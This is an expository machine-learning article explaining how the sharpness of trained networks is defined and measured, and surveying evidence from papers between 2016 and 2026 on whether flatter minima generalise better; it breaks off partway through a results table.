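# Why the correlation between sharpness and generalisation changes sign across architectures, datasets and training settings

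## How sharpness is defined and how its link to generalisation is measured

The sharpness of a trained neural network is the amount by which its training loss rises when its weights change slightly. A solution is called flat if this rise is very small and sharp if it is steep. Many researchers have expected flatter networks to generalise better, meaning that they perform better on data outside the training set, and some training methods are designed to find flat solutions for that reason. But depending on the architecture, dataset and training settings, sharper networks have higher, about the same or lower error on such data than flatter ones. It helps to define the measurements exactly before asking why, because "sharpness" can refer to a dozen or more quantities and "generalisation" to at least three.

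### Loss, error and the generalisation gap

A neural network computes a function that depends on its weights, a long list of numbers written as a vector w. A loss function measures how far the network's output on one example is from the correct answer, and the training loss L(w) is the average loss over the training set. Training moves w step by step against the gradient of L, the vector of its first derivatives. The steps lead towards a minimum, where the gradient is zero and no small change to w lowers L.

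Modern networks have more than enough weights to fit their training data, so the training loss has many minima. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) point out in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* that minima with similar training loss can differ greatly in their loss on new data. It would therefore be useful to have a second quantity, computed from the training set alone, that could distinguish minima that generalise well from those that generalise poorly.

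Test error is the share of unseen examples, drawn from the same source as the training data, that the network gets wrong. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, rank networks by the gap, which can give a different order from ranking by test error. For example, a network with 0% training error and 10% test error has a gap of ten points, while one with 30% and 35% has a gap of only five but is worse on unseen examples. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, warn that in their own benchmark, picking the run with the smallest gap can mean picking one with lower accuracy everywhere.

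Ranking networks by generalisation gap gives nearly the same order as ranking them by test error when every network fits its training data almost perfectly. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) kept only networks with at most 1% training error in their experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so the two rankings nearly match. Not all of their networks for ImageNet, a much larger image collection, reached that level. For these networks, they computed sharpness's correlation with both the gap and test error, and found small differences that did not change their conclusions.

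Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is the error on data that differ systematically from the training data. CIFAR-10-C, for example, consists of the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions added and the labels unchanged. Nakai and colleagues compute two OOD gaps. The first is training accuracy minus accuracy on the corrupted images, and the second is clean test accuracy minus accuracy on the corrupted images. Only the first includes the drop in accuracy from the training data to the clean test data.

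### Average-case and worst-case sharpness

*Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), a survey, describes a sharp minimum as one around which the training function rises rapidly within a small neighbourhood, and a flat minimum as one around which it varies slowly over a large one. For example, a network with a single weight w and loss ½aw² has its minimum at w = 0. If a = 1, moving the weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.005. If a = 100, the same move raises it by 0.5. Both minima have a loss of zero, so the training loss alone cannot distinguish them. The usual intuition is that the flatter minimum generalises better. If the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, a shift of 0.1 raises the loss at w = 0 only a little when a = 1, but much more when a = 100.

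Real networks have millions of weights, and a perturbation can go in any direction. Average-case sharpness takes a random direction. It adds to each weight an independent Gaussian number with mean zero and standard deviation ρ, and averages the rise in loss over many such draws:

S_avg(ρ) = E[L(w + δ)] − L(w), with δ ~ N(0, ρ²I)

Worst-case sharpness takes the most damaging perturbation of a limited size:

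S_max(ρ) = max L(w + δ) − L(w), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ

Here ρ is the radius, and the double bars denote a norm, which measures the size of δ. The two common choices are the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, so the permitted perturbations fill a ball. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value among the entries of δ, so the permitted perturbations fill a cube, and each weight can move by up to ρ regardless of the others.

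Andriushchenko and colleagues estimate average-case sharpness by drawing 100 random perturbations for each batch of data. For worst-case sharpness, they search for the maximum with 20 steps of gradient ascent on the loss, using Auto-PGD, an algorithm that sets its own step size. The search can miss the true maximum, so the result is a lower bound. They compute sharpness separately on eight batches of 256 training points and average the results. This is called m-sharpness, where m is the batch size. The choice of m affects worst-case sharpness because each batch has its own worst direction.

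Radii from different papers are often not comparable. *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) rescales every random perturbation to length exactly ρ. A Gaussian perturbation with standard deviation ρ per weight has a typical length of ρ√p, where p is the number of weights, which is ten thousand times ρ for a network with a hundred million weights.

### What the definitions measure at a small radius

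When the perturbation is small, a Taylor expansion shows what each definition picks up. Write g for the gradient at w and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Then

L(w + δ) − L(w) = gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + terms of third order in δ

For average-case sharpness, the first term vanishes on averaging, since a random perturbation goes uphill as often as downhill. In the second term, the entries of δ are independent with variance ρ², so the products of different entries average to zero and only the diagonal of H survives:

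S_avg(ρ) ≈ ½ρ² tr(H)

The trace tr(H) is the sum of H's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one of a set of perpendicular directions, so average-case sharpness at small radius adds up the curvature over all these directions.

For worst-case sharpness at a minimum, g = 0 and only the quadratic term remains. Among perturbations of Euclidean length at most ρ, the one that makes δᵀHδ largest points along the direction of greatest curvature, which gives

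S_max(ρ) ≈ ½ρ² λmax(H)

where λmax is the largest eigenvalue. The two measures can put the same pair of minima in opposite orders. Suppose the loss around minimum A has curvatures 100 and 1, and around minimum B has curvatures 60 and 60. At ρ = 0.1, average-case sharpness is 0.505 for A and 0.6 for B, so A is flatter. Worst-case sharpness is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so A is sharper.

Away from a minimum the gradient g is not zero, and the worst perturbation of a small enough size ρ follows the gradient and raises the loss by about ρ‖g‖. This gradient term shrinks in proportion to ρ, while the curvature term shrinks in proportion to ρ², so the gradient term is larger when ρ is small enough. With a gradient of length 0.1, a largest curvature of 100 and a radius of 0.001, the gradient term can contribute 0.0001 and the curvature term at most 0.00005. The same formula therefore measures curvature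 in a network trained to a minimum, but mostly the size of the gradient in one whose training stopped earlier. Andriushchenko and colleagues imposed their 1% limit on training error partly for this reason. The ℓ∞ version behaves the same way, except that its gradient term is ρ times the sum of the absolute entries of g, and its curvature term is a maximum over a cube, which in general is not λmax.

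### Adaptive sharpness and logit normalisation

The definitions so far allow a weight of 0.001 to move as far as a weight of 10. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, introduced adaptive sharpness, which perturbs each weight in proportion to its own size, because some rescalings of the weights leave a network's function unchanged and yet change its ordinary sharpness. In the average case the perturbation of weight i becomes

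δᵢ ~ N(0, ρ²wᵢ²)

and in the worst case the constraint ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ becomes

‖δ ⊘ |w|‖ ≤ ρ

where ⊘ means division entry by entry. With the ℓ∞ norm and ρ = 0.002, a radius that Andriushchenko and colleagues use for ImageNet models, no weight may change by more than 0.2% of its value. Kwon and colleagues also define a filter-wise version, which scales all the weights of one convolution filter by the norm of that filter.

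The small-radius expansion carries over if a rescaled Hessian H̃, with entries Hᵢⱼ|wᵢ||wⱼ|, takes the place of H.

| Variant (ℓ2 norm for the worst case) | Permitted perturbation | Leading term at a minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Gaussian, standard deviation ρ for every weight | ½ρ² tr(H) |
| Worst-case | Any δ of length at most ρ | ½ρ² λmax(H) |
| Adaptive average-case | Gaussian, standard deviation ρ times the weight's size | ½ρ² tr(H̃), which is ½ρ² Σ Hᵢᵢwᵢ² |
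| Adaptive worst-case | Any δ of length at most ρ after division by weight size | ½ρ² λmax(H̃) |

Logit normalisation deals with the scale of the output. The logits of a classifier are its raw scores f₁, …, f_K for the K classes, before their conversion to probabilities. Multiplying them all by a positive constant changes the loss but never the predicted class. Andriushchenko and colleagues adopt a remedy that they credit to Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2019), in *Normalized Flat Minima*, and divide the logits for each input by their standard deviation before measuring sharpness:

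f̃ᵢ = fᵢ / √( (1/K) Σⱼ (fⱼ − f̄)² )

with f̄ the mean of the K logits. The scores (2, 0, −2) and (20, 0, −20) both become roughly (1.22, 0, −1.22).

On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues evaluate twelve sharpness measures, which combine different choices of norm, average or worst case, standard or adaptive scaling, and normalised or raw logits. They compute each measure at four radii, giving 48 sharpness values per network.

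Sharpness can also serve as a training target. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), introduced by Foret and colleagues, minimises the highest training loss within distance ρ of the current weights. Finding that maximum exactly would take too much computation, so each update takes one step of length ρ along the gradient, computes a new gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The batch size affects which measure of sharpness SAM reduces. Wen and colleagues proved that SAM on the full training set drifts towards minima with a small λmax(H), while SAM on one example at a time drifts towards minima with a small tr(H). Their proof assumes that ρ and the learning rate are small and that the minima form a connected surface.

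### Ranking models with Kendall's τ

To test whether sharpness goes with error, researchers train or collect many networks, measure both quantities on each, and compare the two rankings. The usual statistic is Kendall's τ, which works on pairs of models. Weisstein, in *Kendall Tau*, calls a pair concordant if the two quantities put its members in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n models,

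τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

For example, four models might have sharpness 1, 2, 3 and 4 and test errors of 5, 7, 6 and 8 per cent. They form six pairs. The second and third models are discordant, because the third is sharper but has the lower error. The other five pairs are concordant, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

Kendall's τ runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. It depends only on order, so it is unaffected by the size of the gaps between sharpness values, which can span several orders of magnitude. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2, so a τ of 0.3 means 65% of pairs and a τ of −0.4 means 30%. The version that Nakai and colleagues use counts tied pairs as zero.

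From here on, a positive τ means that sharper models have higher error, as expected if flatness helps, and a negative τ means that they have lower error. Papers that correlate sharpness with accuracy instead of error reverse the sign, and the wording is sometimes loose enough to mislead. One version of the abstract of Andriushchenko and colleagues reports a negative correlation of sharpness "with out-of-distribution error", while the version in the conference proceedings reports a negative correlation "with OOD generalization". Both versions conclude that sharper minima can generalise better, which follows from the first wording, but the second, read literally, would imply the opposite.

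### How much a given τ is worth

Even if sharpness and error had nothing to do with each other, τ would rarely come out at exactly zero. Under independence its standard error is

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

Valz and McLeod derive this formula in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ* by counting discordant pairs. The models are added one at a time in order of increasing sharpness. If error is unrelated to sharpness, the j-th model is equally likely to have 0, 1, …, j − 1 earlier models with higher error. This count has variance (j² − 1)/12, and because the counts are independent, their variances add up to n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72. Converting the total count of discordant pairs to the scale of τ gives the formula.

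The standard error of τ is about 0.10 for 50 models and 0.05 for 200. For the four models above it is 0.49, and a τ of 0.67 or more would occur by chance one time in six. For more than ten observations, the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kendall coefficient of rank correlation* gives a normal approximation, under which significance at the 5% level requires a τ beyond roughly ±0.19 with 50 models and ±0.09 with 200. If a study tests 48 variants of sharpness and none has any real association with error, two or three can still be expected to pass.

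The formula assumes that the models are independent observations, but in most collections they are not. Typically, a researcher picks a few values for each hyperparameter (a setting fixed before training, such as the learning rate or batch size) and trains a network for every combination. Networks that share settings resemble one another in both sharpness and error. If 200 networks come from ten near-identical runs of each of 20 configurations, they provide about as much information as 20 independent networks, and the standard error is nearer 0.16 than 0.05.

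The formula can fail badly when observations depend on one another. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, proved that the standard deviation of τ between two unrelated random walks stays at about 0.33 however long the walks become, whereas the ordinary 5% test at 2,000 observations treats anything beyond 0.029 as significant. Random walks are an extreme case, and the 0.33 figure doesn't predict the spread for networks, but a large n doesn't make the test reliable for networks either if the dependence is strong. Some collections of networks do come close to meeting the assumption of independence, such as the 50 fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT that Andriushchenko and colleagues examine, which differ only in their random seed.

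Jiang and colleagues note that a hyperparameter may change both a measure and the generalisation gap, so the two can be correlated even if the measure has no effect on the gap. To partly correct for this, they use a granulated τ. They compute τ only among networks that differ in a single hyperparameter, average over all values of the others, and then average over hyperparameters. They give the example of a hypothetical measure that reflects a network's depth perfectly and is otherwise random, which would have an ordinary τ of 0.36 in their collection but a granulated τ of 0.11.

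*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues against averaging a measure's performance across settings, because a measure that ranks networks well when the training set grows and badly when the learning rate changes can still have a respectable mean. The paper argues for judging each measure by its worst setting, and none of its 24 candidates did better than chance by that standard. The standard seems right for explaining generalisation, but rather severe if the aim is only to predict it within a known range of settings.

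The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. Jiang and colleagues vary depth and width along with the training settings. Andriushchenko and colleagues set sharpness a less demanding test by computing τ only among networks with the same architecture and training examples. They argue that sharpness is a geometric property of one loss surface, and that changing either would change the surface.

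### The strong and the weak hypothesis

Andriushchenko and colleagues separate two claims that people tend to conflate when they say that flat minima generalise better. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, which would be consistent with a causal link. The weak hypothesis is that the models with the lowest sharpness generalise well, so flatness might be sufficient but not necessary for good generalisation.

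A high positive τ supports the strong hypothesis. The weak hypothesis concerns only the flattest models and can hold even when τ is zero. If the four models above instead had errors of 5, 8, 7 and 6 per cent, in order of increasing sharpness, the flattest model would have the lowest error, but three pairs would be concordant and three discordant, so τ would be 0. Testing the weak hypothesis requires looking at the flat end of the scatter plot, where a cluster of models with high error is evidence against it whatever the value of τ.

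## The case that flatter minima generalise better

The usual intuition for flatness is that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, but this doesn't explain why changing the data should act like shifting the weights. Supporters of flatness also have two more careful arguments, from data compression and from statistical learning theory, and experiments published between 2016 and 2021.

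### Fewer bits of precision

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber put forward the compression argument in the 1990s. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) explains it through the principle of minimum description length, which holds that statistical models generalise better if they take fewer bits to write down. A code of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ networks. When b is small compared with the amount of training data, there are few candidates, so none is likely to fit all the examples by luck.

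The weights at a flat minimum can be stored in fewer bits because rounding them raises the loss less. In the earlier example of a single weight with loss ½aw², if rounding may raise the loss by at most 0.005, the stored weight can be off by 0.1 when a = 1 but by only 0.01 when a = 100. If the weight could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, the flat minimum requires a grid of 100 possible values, or about 6.6 bits, and the sharp one a grid of 1,000, or about 10 bits.

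With many weights, the number of bits needed to specify them is a sum over the directions of curvature. If every direction is allowed the same rise in loss, each adds half the base-2 logarithm of its curvature, so the total depends on the product of the curvatures. The minimum with curvatures 100 and 1 therefore needs fewer bits than the one with 60 and 60. Average-case sharpness also ranks the first minimum as flatter, but worst-case sharpness ranks the second as flatter, so the argument does not support every measure of sharpness equally.

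### A bound on the loss under weight noise

The argument from learning theory uses PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct"), which apply to a network whose weights are drawn at random from a probability distribution. Before seeing the data, one chooses a distribution called the prior, such as a Gaussian centred on zero. After training, one chooses a second distribution, the posterior, here a Gaussian with standard deviation ρ centred on the trained weights w. The bound limits the posterior's average loss on new data to its average loss on the training data plus a penalty for the distance between posterior and prior.

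Kwon and colleagues write out one version in a proof. With p weights, N training examples and L_D for the expected loss on new data, the following holds with probability at least 1 − q over the draw of the training set:

E[L_D(w + δ)] ≤ E[L(w + δ)] + √( (¼ p log(1 + ‖w‖²/(pρ²)) + log(N/q) + C) / (N − 1) ), with δ ~ N(0, ρ²I)

C stands for smaller terms. The first term on the right equals L(w) + S_avg(ρ), the training loss plus average-case sharpness. More noise (a larger ρ) shrinks the square root but raises the training loss under noise. At a flat minimum, ρ can be large with little increase in that loss, so the bound can be lower.

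The left-hand side still describes a noisy network. To extend the bound to the network without noise, Kwon and colleagues assume that adding noise to the weights does not lower the expected loss on new data. They also replace the average over the noise with a maximum over a region that contains almost all of it, which turns average-case sharpness into worst-case sharpness. This loosens the bound, because the maximum is at least as large as the average.

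The penalty is often so large that the bound is vacuous. For a million weights, 50,000 training images and noise about as large as a typical weight, the square root is roughly 1.9, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Dziugaite and Roy obtained non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bounds in 2017 by optimising the posterior. However, Jiang and colleagues judge that almost all existing bounds are vacuous for current deep learning tasks, and that the proofs of these bounds cannot yet serve as evidence of a causal link.

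Even a tight bound need not rank networks correctly. If network A has a bound of 0.9 and an error of 0.05, and network B has a bound of 0.6 and an error of 0.10, both bounds are true but they rank the networks in the wrong order. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the VC-dimension as an example, a classical measure of how many labellings a class of models can fit. A larger VC-dimension weakens the guarantee in a generalisation bound, yet Jiang and colleagues found a τ of −0.251 between VC-dimension and the generalisation gap.

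Dziugaite and colleagues give a simpler example of how a quantity can appear in a valid bound without affecting the error. A linear classifier predicts from the sign of w·x, so doubling w changes neither its predictions nor its error. But one bound for support vector machines, a standard method of fitting such classifiers, grows with ‖w‖. The norm of the fitted w reflects how the data lie, because the method picks the smallest w that separates the classes by a required margin. Bounds that include sharpness make it a reasonable candidate for predicting generalisation, but experiments are needed to show how well it does so.

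### Large and small batches

Keskar and colleagues wanted to know why networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data. They trained six networks with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, from five random starting points each, until the loss stopped improving. Their measure of sharpness is worst-case and partly adaptive. They let each weight wᵢ move by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), take the largest rise in loss they can find, divide it by one plus the original loss, and multiply by 100. The table gives their averages at ε = 0.001.

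| Network and data | Test accuracy, small / large batch (%) | Sharpness, small / large batch |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.03 / 97.81 | 1.2 / 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.02 / 59.45 | 1.4 / 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04 / 77.26 | 28.6 / 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24 / 87.26 | 8.7 / 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58 / 46.45 | 29.9 / 259 |
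| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08 / 57.81 | 12.8 / 422 |

The large-batch solutions were 9 to 220 times as sharp as the small-batch ones, and less accurate in all six cases. Their loss rose steeply only within a subspace of about 5% of the directions.

Keskar and colleagues propose that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys until they settle in a wide one. To test this, they trained with small batches for 100 passes through the data, saved the weights after each pass, and continued training from each saved point with large batches. The large-batch runs that started from weights saved in the first few passes ended at sharper, less accurate solutions than those that started later.

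One of the remedies Keskar and colleagues tried fits the account less well. When they added rotated, shifted and mirrored images to the training data, the deep CIFAR-100 network reached 65.88% accuracy with large batches and 63.05% with small ones. The large-batch solution still had a sharpness of 271. They did not report the small-batch sharpness for this experiment but described it as similar to the earlier values. If so, the large-batch solution was about twenty times as sharp as the small-batch one and also more accurate.

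A comparison that varies only batch size cannot show that sharpness affects accuracy, because batch size might affect the two separately. For example, it might affect accuracy through the number of weight updates. One pass through 50,000 images takes 196 updates with batches of 256 but only ten with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) recounts that the accuracy gap between small and large batches had seemed to persist even when researchers trained until the loss stopped falling. But *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* describes later work that traced the gap to the smaller number of updates and closed it by adjusting that number.

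### Thousands of networks

Jiang and colleagues varied seven hyperparameters: batch size, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout (switching off random units during training), depth, width and the optimiser. Every combination of three values for each gave 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), brought the total above 10,000. They stopped training at a fixed training loss, not after a fixed number of passes through the data, because otherwise the training loss alone would have predicted much of the generalisation gap.

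Among more than 40 measures, those based on sharpness did best overall. The most successful one is the inverse of the largest perturbation, relative to the size of each weight, that keeps the training error at or below 10%, whereas the usual definition fixes the radius and records the rise in loss. On CIFAR-10, this measure's τ with the generalisation gap was 0.484, so it put about 74% of pairs in the right order, and its granulated τ was 0.516. On SVHN the figures were 0.568 and 0.517. Jiang and colleagues also ranked the CIFAR-10 networks by their true gap plus random noise of two percentage points, which gave a τ of 0.714 and a granulated τ of 0.487. The sharpness measure beat this noisy ranking only on granulated τ.

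They also tried to rule out confounders, which are third quantities, such as the learning rate, that affect both sharpness and error. They calculated how much knowing which of two networks is sharper reduces uncertainty about which has the larger gap, when up to two hyperparameters are already known. In the least favourable case the reduction was about 5%, compared with 16% for the noisy ranking and almost nothing for random numbers, so a weak association remained.

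In the same experiments, the tightness of a bound was a poor guide to how well it ranked networks by generalisation. The bound with worst-case sharpness is looser than the one with average-case sharpness, but it had the higher τ, 0.400 against 0.293. When Jiang and colleagues put their best measure back into the full generalisation bound they had derived for it, τ fell to −0.158. Across changes in depth alone, τ was −0.909, the same as for a plain count of the weights, which suggests that network size dominated the other terms in the bound.

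Later papers have sometimes overstated this study's results. *FAM* (2023), which proposes a flatness penalty for training, cites the study as showing that all flatness-based measures correlate highly with performance, but one PAC-Bayes measure in the study had a τ of only 0.064.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon and colleagues compared adaptive sharpness with ordinary sharpness by training a WideResNet, a convolutional network with shortcut connections between layers, on CIFAR-10. They used 625 combinations of batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, and kept the networks with more than 99% training accuracy. τ rose from 0.174 for ordinary sharpness to 0.636 for adaptive sharpness with the ℓ2 norm, and from 0.257 to 0.616 with the ℓ∞ norm.

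The table compares their ℓ∞ results with those for two measures from Jiang and colleagues. Each row up to "width" gives the average τ among networks that differ only in the hyperparameter it names.

| Hyperparameter varied | Jiang and colleagues, worst-case bound | Jiang and colleagues, best measure | Kwon and colleagues, ordinary | Kwon and colleagues, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.542 | 0.570 | 0.777 | 0.817 |
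| Learning rate | 0.716 | 0.762 | 0.797 | 0.806 |
| Weight decay | 0.591 | 0.741 | −0.469 | 0.656 |
| Dropout | −0.359 | 0.148 | 0.161 | 0.225 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | 0.297 | – | – |
| Depth | 0.816 | 0.824 | – | – |
| Width | 0.185 | 0.269 | – | – |
| Granulated τ | 0.398 | 0.516 | 0.316 | 0.626 |
| Overall τ | 0.400 | 0.484 | 0.257 | 0.616 |

Most of the improvement that Kwon and colleagues found comes from weight decay. This is probably because weight decay shrinks the weights, so a perturbation of fixed size disturbs them more and the network looks sharper even as its generalisation gap narrows. Scaling the perturbation to the weights removes this effect.

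These correlations are probably too high, because for each measure Kwon and colleagues tried a range of radii and kept the one that correlated best with the generalisation gap on these same networks. They chose the radius for ordinary sharpness in the same way, so its comparison with adaptive sharpness is more reliable than either figure alone. Even with this selection, adaptive sharpness with the ℓ2 norm had a slightly negative τ for dropout (−0.092).

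### Relative flatness

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, set out to explain why the correlation exists at all. They treat the lower layers of a network as a feature extractor φ, followed by a layer with weight matrix w and a function g, so that the output is g(wφ(x)). For any matrix A,

w(φ(x) + Aφ(x)) = (w + wA)φ(x)

so changing the features of an example has exactly the same effect as changing the weights. A flat minimum is therefore one at which the loss barely rises when the features of the training examples move a little and their labels stay the same. If new examples resemble training examples whose features have moved a little, and have the same labels, the network will do well on them too.

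The measure that comes out of this argument is relative flatness:

κ(w) = Σₛ Σₜ ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ · tr(Hₛₜ)

Here wₛ is row s of the weight matrix, ⟨wₛ, wₜ⟩ is the inner product of rows s and t, and Hₛₜ is the block of the Hessian with the second derivatives for those rows. Despite the name, a large κ means a sharp minimum. Multiplying this layer's weights by 10 and dividing another layer's by 10 can leave the network's function unchanged. In that case the inner products grow a hundredfold, the Hessian block shrinks a hundredfold, and κ stays the same.

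For a layer with a single row, κ is ‖w‖² tr(H). With weights 3 and 4 and diagonal curvatures 2 and 1, it equals 25 × 3 = 75. The corresponding sum in average-case adaptive sharpness is 2 × 9 + 1 × 16 = 34. The two differ most when a weight near zero has high curvature, because that curvature adds almost nothing to adaptive sharpness but is multiplied by the full ‖w‖² in κ.

Petzka and colleagues prove that relative flatness, κ, approximates the generalisation gap at a minimum under two main conditions: the training examples must represent the data well in feature space, and labels must be roughly constant in a small neighbourhood of each example. On synthetic data, they moved the classes closer together until the second condition failed, and the correlation between κ and the gap disappeared. They also trained LeNet5, a small convolutional network, to 110 minima on CIFAR-10 by varying the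 starting point, learning rate, batch size and optimiser. κ correlated with the gap more strongly than did the trace of the Hessian, the norm of the weights or a PAC-Bayes measure from Jiang and colleagues.

### Averages that hide failures

Dziugaite and colleagues judge a measure by its worst setting because, they argue, an average hides the cases from which researchers could learn why the measure fails. The dropout row of the table is an example. The worst-case bound has a respectable granulated τ of 0.398, but it tends to rank networks that differ only in dropout in the wrong order.

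One study compared over 1.6 million pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes. Every generalisation measure had at least one setting in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change in error. Most measures predicted the effect of training set size well. None predicted the effects of width and depth consistently well, although some PAC-Bayes measures did so in a large share of the settings. Measures based on the norm of the weights predicted the effect of learning rate better than the rest.

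The criticism is a strong objection to sharpness as a general explanation, but a weaker one to a narrower claim. Width, depth and training set size all change the loss surface, and Andriushchenko and colleagues do not claim that sharpness can rank networks across different surfaces. This defence does not cover dropout or the learning rate. *Position* (2025) has since described many generalisation measures as fragile, and its tests include several PAC-Bayes flatness measures.

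### A bound for transformers

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) extends the PAC-Bayes argument to small transformers that learn functions of T bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s in some subset of the bits is even or odd. The function's degree D is the size of the largest subset, and its sparsity s is the number of parities in the sum.

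Their proof begins with a transformer built by hand to compute the function exactly. They show that the trace of its Hessian grows no faster than sD³, and they bound its weight norm as well. They then assume that training finds a network that fits the training data perfectly and has neither a larger norm nor a higher sharpness than the handmade one. For N training examples and weight noise of standard deviation ρ, the expected loss on new data is, with probability at least 1 − q, at most

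ρ²(O(sD³) + P) + 2√( (Σ²/2N) · (O(D³ + sD log²T)/(2ρ²) + ln(1/q)) )

P accounts for the change in curvature under the noise, and Σ accounts for how much the loss varies across inputs. A larger ρ raises the sharpness term but lowers the norm term.

The assumption about training held in their experiments, where the trained networks had about a hundredth of the sharpness and norm of the handmade ones for functions of degree 1 to 5. The bound is less secure. For 20 bits, degree 2 and sparsity 10, it is non-vacuous with 8,192 training examples only if one replaces P with an estimate from measurements. With a fully proved P, it needs about two billion examples, but there are only about a million different 20-bit inputs.

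Lintilhac and Shaikh also bound a transformer's error on the parity of all T bits. The bound grows linearly with T if the transformer writes out intermediate results, as in chain-of-thought reasoning, and exponentially if it has to answer in one pass. In their experiments, the generalisation gap grew faster than linearly with the degree of the function, as the bound predicts. These are comparisons between harder and easier functions, so they don't test whether the flatter of two transformers trained on the same function has the lower error. Vardhan, Taheri and Mazumdar (2026), in *Flatness and Generalization*, come closer to answering that question by proving that the flattest solutions generalise in certain two-layer networks, under assumptions about the data.

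### The networks and data behind the evidence

Apart from the digit and speech networks of Keskar and colleagues and the synthetic data of Petzka and colleagues, the correlations reported above from 2016 to 2021 come from convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or SVHN, whose images are only 32 by 32 pixels. Jiang and colleagues acknowledged that their own study covered only small architectures, two image datasets and classification. All the networks were trained from random weights rather than fine-tuned after pretraining on a large general dataset, and none of the experiments measured sharpness in transformers or on ImageNet. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these settings and found correlations that were near zero or negative.

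## Where the correlation is positive, absent or negative

In 2023, Andriushchenko and colleagues published 456 values of τ from six collections of networks. Each measures the correlation between one variant of sharpness and the error on one test set. The values range from −0.68 to +0.46. Their sign can change with the architecture, the pretraining data, the test set or the definition of sharpness.

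### Six collections of networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues trained two of the collections themselves, both on CIFAR-10. One has 200 ResNet-18s, convolutional networks with 18 layers and shortcut connections. The other has 200 vision transformers (ViTs), which cut an image into square patches and combine information across them by attention, a learned weighting, instead of convolution. Each network trained for 200 passes through the data, with a random learning rate between 0.05 and 5 for ResNets and between 0.005 and 0.5 for ViTs. About a third of the networks trained normally and the rest with SAM at one of two radii. A random half used augmentation (random changes to the training images), and a random half used mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels. The 1% limit on training error then excluded more ViTs than ResNets.

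Two further collections contain larger ViTs that Steiner and colleagues had released. The networks in the first were trained only on ImageNet-1k, the usual version of ImageNet with 1,000 classes. Those in the second were trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset with about 21,000 classes, and then on ImageNet-1k. Both collections vary the same settings: seven kinds of augmentation, two strengths of weight decay, two settings for dropout and stochastic depth (skipping random layers during training), and two learning rates for a final stage of fine-tuning. This gives 56 combinations. The first collection includes all 56 networks, but the second has 54 because Andriushchenko and colleagues left out two with errors close to 100%.

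The fifth collection contains CLIP, a model pretrained to match images with their captions, and 71 copies of it that Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on ImageNet. They chose the learning rate, number of passes, weight decay, augmentation and label smoothing (a softening of the training labels) at random. The sixth contains 50 copies of BERT that were fine-tuned on a language task and differ only in their random seed.

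For the CIFAR-10 networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues computed 48 variants of sharpness on eight batches of 128 training images. For the other four collections, they used eight batches of 256 examples and computed 12 variants, all adaptive and based on the ℓ∞ norm. The 12 variants are worst-case and average-case sharpness, with and without logit normalisation, at three radii each. In the average-case ℓ∞ variants, each weight's perturbation is drawn uniformly from an interval instead of from a Gaussian.

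For CIFAR-10, they also found that searching for the worst perturbation with 200 steps instead of 20 made no visible difference, and that batches of 16 gave nearly the same trends as batches of 128. Using augmented images had a larger effect. When they measured the average-case sharpness of the ResNets on these images, τ fell to −0.74 at the largest radius. All the other values reported here come from training data without augmentation.

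The table gives the lowest and highest τ in each collection. The threshold is the value beyond which a single τ differs from zero at the 5% level, according to the standard error for independent models. The CIFAR-10 threshold is calculated for all 200 networks, but not all of them remained, so the true thresholds are somewhat higher, especially for the ViTs. The OOD column leaves out ImageNet-V2, a fresh test set drawn in the same way as ImageNet's own.

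| Collection | Models | Variants of sharpness | 5% threshold | τ with test error | τ with OOD error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | up to 200 | 48 | ±0.09 | −0.53 to +0.30 | −0.62 to +0.24 |
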